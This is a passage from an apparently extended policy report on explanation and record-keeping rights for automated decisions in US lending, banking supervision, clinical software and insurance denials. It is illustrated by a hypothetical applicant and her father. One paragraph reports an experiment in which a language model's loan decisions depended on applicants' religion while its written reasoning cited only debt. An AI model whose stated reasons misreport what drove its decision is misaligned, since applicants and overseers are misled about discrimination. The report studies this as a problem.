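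They also doubted that individual explanations can reveal unfairness to a group. Later evidence supports this doubt, since researchers found the effect of religion on a language model's loan decisions only by comparing many pairs of applications. If every refused applicant in Pruitt's neighborhood received an accurate letter about card balances, none of them could tell from it that the address had counted against them all. BEUC is therefore too optimistic that explanations will expose discrimination, unless someone collects and compares them.

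Defenders of the right can reply that it works even when few people use it. A lender that may have to explain any refusal has a reason to choose a model it can explain, keep the inputs and check its vendor's documents before signing a contract. This is plausible, and refusal notices have had a similar effect in the United States, but it is hard to measure how many lenders have chosen differently because of the GDPR. A lender could instead keep an opaque model and buy software that writes reassuring letters about it, whether or not the letters are accurate.

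The case for the right is strongest where the explanation leads to a new decision. BEUC asks for guidelines that tie explanations to enforcement and redress, which seems more important than making the letters clearer. If Pruitt learns in Vienna that her card limit was wrong, she can have it corrected, but the correction does not by itself reopen the refusal, so she would have to contest the decision or apply again. The Korean credit law goes further because it would let her ask for a new calculation, and with the correct limit she would get the loan.

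## United States rules for lending and banking

In the United States, Joan Pruitt has the same right to reasons whether software or a person refused her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and certain other traits. Since 1976 it has also required them to give refused applicants specific reasons. Pruitt would get a shorter explanation than the one the CJEU described in its Austrian judgment, but she would normally get it within a month and would not have to sue for it.

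### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which details the ECOA's requirements, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the notice does not give the principal reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. Similar duties apply when a lender closes someone's account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the main requirements. A lender cannot tell Pruitt only that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. Regulation B's official commentary gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason. The lender does not have to explain how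 or why a factor counted against her, so "Card balances too high relative to limits" is enough. Pruitt has no right under this rule to learn that the figure was 81 percent or that 45 percent would have got her the loan.

The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. It lets lenders identify those reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed, so two lenders could lawfully give Pruitt different reasons for the same score.

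The lender also has to know which stage of the decision led to the refusal. If the scoring model rejects an applicant, the reasons in the notice must come from the factors it scored. If the applicant passes the model and an underwriter then refuses the loan over an unstable job history, the notice must cite the job history. A lender that logged only the final result could not reliably tell these cases apart.

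The requirement is harder to meet when a language model recommends the refusal. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model's decisions sometimes depended on an applicant's religion, but its written reasoning mentioned only debt. A lender that copied its reasons from that text would send an inaccurate notice, probably without knowing it.

### Finding an error in the credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives Pruitt separate rights because the lender used her credit report. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Act's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers that act against someone because of such a report.

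| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | A company acts against someone partly because of a credit report |
| What the company must disclose | The principal reasons for its decision | The bureau's name, any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered that score |
| How many factors | Usually no more than four | Up to four, or five if the number of credit inquiries is a key factor |

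The two lists can differ. Suppose Pruitt's lender bought a bureau score of 640 and used it alongside income and other features. The bureau's key factors might explain why the score was 640 instead of 700, but her income might have been the main reason for the refusal. A lender therefore cannot satisfy the ECOA by copying the bureau's key factors into its notice.

The FCRA notice is also Pruitt's best chance of finding the outdated card limit. The lender must use it to tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report from the bureau, and that she can dispute anything inaccurate. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and it must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong. The lender does not have to reconsider the refusal after a correction, so she would probably have to apply again.

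### Twenty-five months of records

Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the recorded information it used to evaluate the application, and the notice it gave the applicant for 25 months after giving that notice. The period is 12 months for most business loans. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

An applicant has five years to sue under the ECOA. If the lender refused Pruitt in April 2026, it could delete her file in May 2028, but she could sue until April 2031.

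The regulation also does not list model versions, cutoffs or software logs among the records a lender must keep. These arguably count as information the lender used, but a lender could argue that a trained model is not information about a particular application. It might then keep Pruitt's credit report but discard version 7 of its model, and nobody could rerun the decision to check whether the stated reasons were accurate.

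### The withdrawn circular and the law that remains

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders still owe specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. The CFPB added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders would have to check those approximations, which might be impossible for the least interpretable models.

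The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not change the ECOA or Regulation B, so a lender that cannot give accurate reasons still breaks the law. It did remove an explicit statement that lenders must validate their explanation methods, although it is hard to see how a lender could know that its reasons were accurate without validating them. The withdrawal also does not bind state attorneys general, other federal agencies or applicants, all of whom can enforce the law.

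Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be inaccurate. If a lender cut a card limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

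It is less clear whether the CFPB still stands by the 2023 circular, but a lender would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty. The circular imposed no legal requirements of its own. Its central point comes from Regulation B, under which a lender does not comply by ticking the closest item on the form if that item was not a factor in the decision.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

Until July 21, 2026, Regulation B also recognized *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful discrimination because of its effects, even if the lender did not intend them. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. The lender could defend the minimum by showing that it met a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment, but could still lose if another practice would have met that need about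 as well with a smaller disparity.

A CFPB rule issued in April 2026 removed this form of liability from Regulation B. The ECOA still forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, including by deliberately using a proxy for it. A lender that used postcodes in order to refuse Black applicants would still break the law, but one that used them only because they predicted default would no longer violate Regulation B, whatever the effect.

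Suppose Pruitt's lender finds that the default rate in an applicant's postcode accounts for a third of the gap in refusals between White and Black applicants. Dropping this feature would lower the model's AUC only from 0.800 to 0.799. Under the old rule, keeping it would have been a serious legal risk, because the model without it performs almost as well and has a smaller disparity. CFPB examiners had built such alternatives to card issuers' models in reviews the agency reported in 2025. Under the new rule, keeping the feature would not violate Regulation B unless the lender intended to discriminate.

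The change can even discourage the lender from looking for proxies. If the lender tests whether a feature is a proxy and then keeps it, a plaintiff may offer the results as evidence of intent, a risk the lender avoids by not testing. Regulation B protects some self-tests from disclosure, but only those that create new information, such as sending in pairs of trained testers. It does not protect statistical analysis of the lender's own loan files, which is how lenders usually look for proxies.

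Lenders still have some reasons to test. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and some state laws allow them too. Neither the Fair Housing Act nor the ECOA rule would help Pruitt much with an unintentional proxy, because she applied for a personal loan to pay off her cards. A lender might also worry that a later CFPB will restore the old rule, but the ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if the agency later rescinds it or a court strikes it down.

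Supporters of the change, including the CFPB, cite the text of the ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits but lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other civil rights laws. They also argue that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to adjust their models with race in mind, which could itself be unlawful, and discourages them from using accurate predictors.

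Critics reply that Congress had the effects test in mind when it expanded the ECOA in 1976. Committee reports cited the Supreme Court's use of the test in employment cases, and Regulation B included it for almost fifty years. Critics add that intent is a poor standard for software. Training selects whatever patterns predict the target, so a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, as the algorithm that predicted health spending did.

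The supporters' textual argument is reasonable, and a court could accept it. But the critics are right about the practical effect on machine learning. The new rule removes the incentive lenders had to look for harm that is usually unintended, and it leaves them better off if they don't know about it.

### How bank examiners treat models

Bank supervisors look at *model risk management*, a bank's process for testing, approving, monitoring and documenting its models. For 15 years, their main reference was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Under it, banks were to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it was unreliable. They were also to put it through *effective challenge*, a critical review by people with the expertise, independence and authority to get it changed.

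On April 17, 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026) and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends that banks subject models to effective challenge, test them, compare their predictions with outcomes and keep an inventory of them. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.

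The passage on documentation is much less detailed than in 2011. It presents adequate records as helpful for continuity, tracking recommendations and fixing problems, but no longer describes how much a newcomer should be able to understand. At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 is explicitly not enforceable, and examiners will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. If Pruitt's bank had no records explaining its boosted-tree model, an examiner would need to link the missing records to a harm, such as inaccurate refusal notices, before acting.

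The guidance also covers only part of her decision path. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. This includes the bank's scoring model but not a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If a language model checked her file against the bank's lending policy, the guidance would not cover that step, even if it led to the refusal.

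Banks are still responsible for controlling these systems. The American Banker column *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* urges them to base their controls on the risk instead of the footnote. But SR 26-2 gives banks little guidance on what evidence examiners would accept. For systems outside its scope, it only refers banks to their own risk management practices.

The agencies promised in April to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". In May the OCC reported that banks might use such systems more for material financial decisions, and it listed lack of explainability among the challenges (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in June that the request was still only planned. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial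 system* (Pape, 2026) reported on September 24 that state attorneys general had instead urged Congress to act, after the agencies had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), an examiner framework that uses the official term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while SR 26-2 remains the reference for conventional models. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

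Assurance covers documentation and auditability, along with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. This group is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. If a policy required a person to approve every refusal, an examiner would also want evidence that people were reviewing the cases. For the agent that held Pruitt's payment, a log of what the analyst saw would provide some of that evidence.

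According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an AI agent is for, what it must not do, who may start it, which data it may use and when a person must step in. The bank may document these points again after a material change. A bank that treated prompt changes as material would have reviewed the payment agent's new prompt before the agent held Pruitt's payment.

The data governance component covers the data the system receives and the information it creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. It also covers how long the bank keeps this material and who may read it. Under the compliance component, the duty to explain an outcome stays the same even if an opaque system makes the outcome harder to explain.

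All this is harder when a bank relies on vendors. The framework allows testing to account for rented models that the provider keeps updating. It also includes vendor risk under assurance, so a contract alone may not satisfy an examiner who wants evidence that the controls work. Separate 2023 guidance from the federal agencies recommends that banks negotiate rights to information and audits when they hire outside companies. SR 26-2 takes a similar approach to vendors' conventional models. A bank should understand the design, check performance and monitor the results even if it does not receive the code or data.

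Like SR 26-2, the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do. OCC examiners are to apply it in proportion to the bank's size and the consequences of each use. This flexibility makes sense for technology that changes every few months, but it also means two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same incomplete log. The OCC wrote the framework with AI help, had a person review it, and expects to update it regularly.

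Many lenders are outside the OCC's supervision. If Pruitt's online lender is not a bank, the ECOA and FCRA apply to it directly, but the framework and SR 26-2 do not. State agencies license and examine many nonbank lenders and supervise about 79 percent of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, September 16, 2026) reports that the states' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. These materials could give small banks and their examiners a common starting point, since the federal model guidance is aimed mainly at large banks.

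### When a bank may not explain

A bank generally has to file a *suspicious activity report* with the Treasury Department if transactions totaling $5,000 or more look like money laundering or certain other crimes. Federal law bars the bank and its staff from telling anyone involved in the transactions about the report. A warning could let a suspect move the money, destroy records or find out who reported them.

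Pruitt's $2,400 payment alone would not meet that threshold. But suppose the roofer's new account had received ten similar payments within a week and the bank filed a report. The bank could tell Pruitt that it held her payment because the account was 12 days old, since the confidentiality rule does not cover the underlying facts. It could not tell her about the report or give her a case log that mentioned it.

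The bank also should not tell other customers that it has not filed a report about them. If it did, customers who received no such reassurance could guess that it had filed one about them. The Treasury Department's financial crimes office adopted this reasoning when it revised the confidentiality rules in 2010. The safest approach is to decline to comment in every case.

The secrecy rule could conflict with the ECOA if a credit model used past suspicious activity reports as a feature. If such a report were the main reason the model refused someone a loan, the bank would have to either reveal the report in its notice or omit a principal reason for the refusal. A bank can avoid this by keeping past reports out of its credit model and relying on facts it can disclose, such as an income it could not verify.

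The confidentiality of suspicious activity reports also limits who can see the full audit trail. A bank can keep the payment details and the agent's recommendation in the ordinary log and store the decision about whether to file a report in a separate record with restricted access. Government examiners can see both records, but a customer's lawyer or an academic auditor cannot see the restricted one. Even examiners may find gaps, because federal agencies told banks in October 2025 that they do not have to document a decision not to file.

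### State rules on automated decisions

Starting January 1, 2027, rules under California's consumer privacy law will require businesses to tell people before using automated systems for significant decisions, including lending decisions. On request, businesses will have to explain the system's logic and how it affected the result. People will also be able to opt out in some cases.

The rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than one that requires "meaningful" involvement. If Pruitt's underwriter read only the summary, that review would probably not meet the test.

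Pruitt might gain nothing from these rules anyway. California's privacy law excludes personal information that financial companies handle under the main federal financial privacy law, as well as much of the information in credit reports. These exceptions cover most of what a lender knows about an applicant. Lending counts as a significant decision under the rules, but they probably matter more for landlords and employers than for banks.

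Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, assess their systems each year and give reasons for adverse decisions. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments, but still requires companies to explain an automated system's part in an adverse decision. It also lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review. For an applicant like Pruitt, review could be more useful than another letter, because a reviewer could reconsider the refusal using her correct card limit.

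A state can also act without a law specific to AI. Massachusetts based its 2025 case against the student lender Earnest on consumer protection and fair lending laws that predate machine learning. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to put written controls on its models and report to the state on its compliance. Massachusetts objected to the school default rate because of its effects, and Regulation B no longer supports that kind of claim. But the state's consumer protection law does not depend on Regulation B, so Massachusetts could still try to bring a similar case. Whether lenders keep looking for proxies in personal and student loans may now depend largely on how many states bring such cases.

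## United States rules for clinical software and insurance denials

Joan Pruitt's lender must tell her why it refused the loan, but if hospital software warns that her father, Walter, may have sepsis, federal law gives him no similar right to learn what produced the warning. American health law relies mostly on professionals to protect patients. It mainly requires that a doctor be able to check the software's recommendation and that a clinician make any decision to refuse coverage.

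Under the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA, Walter has a right to see the records that a hospital or insurer uses to make decisions about him, normally within 30 days. If the hospital saved his sepsis score of 45, he could ask for it, but the hospital would not have to explain why it was 45.

### The independent-review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

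- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

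To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. Each result should come with relevant facts about the patient and a warning about missing or unexpected values. If a sepsis model assumed Walter was breathing room air because nobody had recorded his oxygen, such a warning would help his doctor discount the score.

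The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the basis for a recommendation, however complex or secret the software is, so a model that people cannot read directly, such as a boosted-tree model, could qualify. But one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, does not qualify, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation most. A developer could use Shapley values to list these variables. The guidance sets no standard for how accurately the list must reflect the model, or for which patient to use as the reference.

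The doctor also needs time to review the basis. The FDA therefore does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, and it lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. It cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows when people must act quickly.

The test depends on what the developer intends and provides, so software can pass even if doctors never open the explanation. In experiments, clinicians have followed faulty advice that they had the means to question.

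The January revision relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte says it expects more products to reach the market without FDA review as a result.

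### A risk score, an X-ray network and a language model

The FDA says it does not intend to regulate the kind of software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If the software uses a simple scorecard, a doctor can add up the points by hand. The same software would be a device if it predicted a heart attack within the next 24 hours, although the arithmetic might be just as easy to check. Adding genetic data with no established relevance would also make it a device.

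A network that looks for pneumonia in a chest X-ray is a medical device, however clear its explanations are, because it analyzes a medical image. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt from device regulation, even if it suggests a diagnosis, because a doctor has already interpreted the image and another doctor can check the suggestion against the report.

The guidance has no separate test for generative AI, and Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) concludes that the usual test applies. Two of the FDA's examples resemble a language model that cites sources. The first program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports, explains how it selected the studies, summarizes the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient. The FDA would exempt it. The second ranks treatments for depression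 but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA would treat it as a device. A language model that listed three article titles under its advice would be more like the depression program.

The FDA's recommendation on data may be harder to meet with a general-purpose language model. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data behind the software represent their own patients, but a hospital that rents a model could tell its doctors little about training text that the developer keeps secret. A developer might address this by having the model draw its recommendations only from a fixed set of published studies, though doctors would still have to trust that the model did so.

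Citations, like written reasoning, may leave out what led to the advice, and the test does not require them to include it. A citation is enough if Walter's doctor can read the study and correctly conclude that the drug suits him. An investigator would need more than that to learn why the model recommended a different drug for a similar patient.

### Devices that change after approval

A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a device that carries more than minimal risk, and needs it again for a significant change. A developer who wants to retrain an AI model every year may therefore need permission repeatedly. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

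FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer lists the intended changes, describes how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the X-ray network, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain yearly on images from new scanners and to release a new version only if it still finds at least 92 percent of pneumonia cases in a fixed test set.

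The manufacturer must document each change, its test results and who approved it. Quality rules require it to keep these records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years. It must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

These records resemble the approvals and test results that Ojewale and colleagues want in an audit trail, but they cover versions of the software rather than individual patients. An investigator would also need the hospital's log to find out which version analyzed Walter's X-ray. FDA inspectors can examine the manufacturer's files, but Walter generally cannot. Developers of exempt software have none of these duties, so they could change a model without telling the FDA.

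### Labels for predictive tools, until December 28

HTI-1 has been the main federal disclosure rule for many tools outside the FDA's reach. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for medical record software, adopted it in December 2023. Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 facts, called *source attributes*, about each predictive tool they supply as part of a certified system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a clinician's blog, summarizes them. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its measured performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

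This information is often called a *model card*. A hospital can use it to judge whether a sepsis model suits its patients. Suppose the card at Walter's hospital gives an AUC of 0.87 and lists blood pressure among the inputs. The card would be the same for every patient, so it could not show whether low blood pressure raised Walter's score or whether someone had typed the reading incorrectly. ONC designed the rule to help users judge a tool before relying on it, not to explain individual scores.

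ONC has now finalized the removal of the model card requirement in a rule called HTI-5. In December 2025 it proposed dropping 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in October. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it drops only 14 criteria and revises seven. According to Nonalgorithmic, the duties to provide model cards and to manage the tools' risks end on December 28, 2026, so both still apply in early December.

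Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record systems, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms, but most of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

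The commenters have the better argument about readers, because a description of training data is useful to a purchasing committee but of little use to a doctor treating Walter at night. ONC's third reason also leaves a gap, because the FDA does not review software that passes the independent-review test. To pass, a developer still has to tell doctors much of what is on the card, including the inputs and the validation results. But no agency checks this before sale, and the FDA's list does not include who paid for the tool or how the developer will monitor it.

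The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so a search for such inputs would have missed it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts and again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

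### What Medicare requires before a denial

Walter's nursing care is covered by a private Medicare Advantage plan. Since January 2024, these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers how this rule applies to software. An algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but the insurer cannot end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

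If Walter's insurer stopped paying on day 17 only because the software had predicted a 17-day stay, it would break this rule. An insurer could comply if it used the prediction only to plan discharge and schedule reviews, which is how UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict.

A written denial must give specific reasons in language the patient can understand. Before ending care in a nursing facility, the insurer must give at least two days' notice. If Walter files a fast appeal, the insurer must also send him a detailed explanation that cites the coverage rule and the facts of his case. The explanation must say more than "You no longer meet our criteria." It could be enough to say that he can walk 150 feet without help and no longer needs daily therapy, which Walter could dispute by showing that he had fallen twice that week.

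These reasons concern the patient's condition, whereas a lender's notice must name the factors the lender scored. A letter to Walter could therefore be accurate and complete without mentioning that software was involved. Leaving that out is defensible if a doctor really decided the case afresh, but the letter is poor evidence of whether that happened.

### California's SB 1120 and other state laws

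California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, made it the first of several states to write the clinician's role into insurance law. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must account for the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data. The insurer must periodically review how the software performs and let state regulators inspect it.

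Other states have chosen different limits:

| State | Main rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland | AI may not deny, delay or change care, and insurers must report whether they used it in denials | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the only basis for a denial, and insurers must disclose its use | January 2026 |
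| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | July 2026 |

An insurer whose doctors confirm nearly every software recommendation could argue that it meets Nebraska's rule, since the software was never the only basis for a denial. The same practice would be harder to defend in Texas, which prohibits software from making a denial even in part. In either state, a regulator would need evidence of what the doctors looked at, and the PxDx case suggests that their signatures would not provide it.

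None of these laws entitles patients to see the algorithm's logic. They also leave many people uncovered. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Walter could not rely on SB 1120 even if he lived in California.

*Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* (MacEachern, 2026) reports that about 50 insurers pledged in June 2025 to scale back prior authorization and explain their decisions more clearly. The insurers also said that medical professionals already review every request refused for clinical reasons and would continue to do so. The pledge is voluntary and does not specify how long a review should take or what the insurer should record.

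### WISeR, Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required patients to get approval in advance. This changed on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI to review requests for more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including an injection for back pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher, Bill Curry, who had for years driven two and a half hours each way for these injections. When he arrived in February, he was told he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later.

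In Texas, a doctor can submit a request through the portal of the contractor, Cohere Health. Its software reads the documents and prompts the doctor for any that are missing. If the software flags the request, a clinician reviews it, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. The patient's doctor can also discuss the request with a Cohere physician in the same specialty. A separate Medicare contractor handles appeals.

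CMS presents the clinicians as the safeguard. In a statement quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), it says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, questions whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

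In the best-known result, from Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the reviewers reversed more than half of what the software did not approve. The arithmetic is right, since 22 of the remaining 38 percentage points later became approvals. But this is not necessarily the software's error rate, because it may have sent a request to a clinician over a missing document, not because Medicare should refuse it. Clinicians did change the outcome often, which is better evidence of real review than a signature. The figures do not show whether the other 16 percent deserved refusal, but CMS could find out by having independent doctors check a random sample.

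The contractors' pay makes such a check more important. Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS pays them less if they score poorly on quality. The appeal rule may be a weak deterrent. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 100 requests, nobody resubmits them, and patients appeal and win as often as KFF found in Medicare Advantage. The contractor would still keep its payment for about 91 of them.

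EFF sued CMS for records in March and published about 1,000 pages in September. Those pages show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm, according to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. A further 800 pages followed in October. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors during the first three months:

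- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for as long as 23 days. The target for a first decision was three days.
- In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- In Washington, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer's portal was still not working a month after its planned opening, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

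A blank letter gives the patient no explanation to dispute, whatever the software or clinician concluded. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. They show that CMS was checking its contractors, although the public learned of this only through the lawsuit.

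Delay can hurt patients even if Medicare eventually approves the request. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The state hospital association ran the survey, and its members pay for the extra paperwork, so an independent count based on the contractors' time-stamped records would be more convincing.

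The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could stop it sooner. In May the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on December 11.
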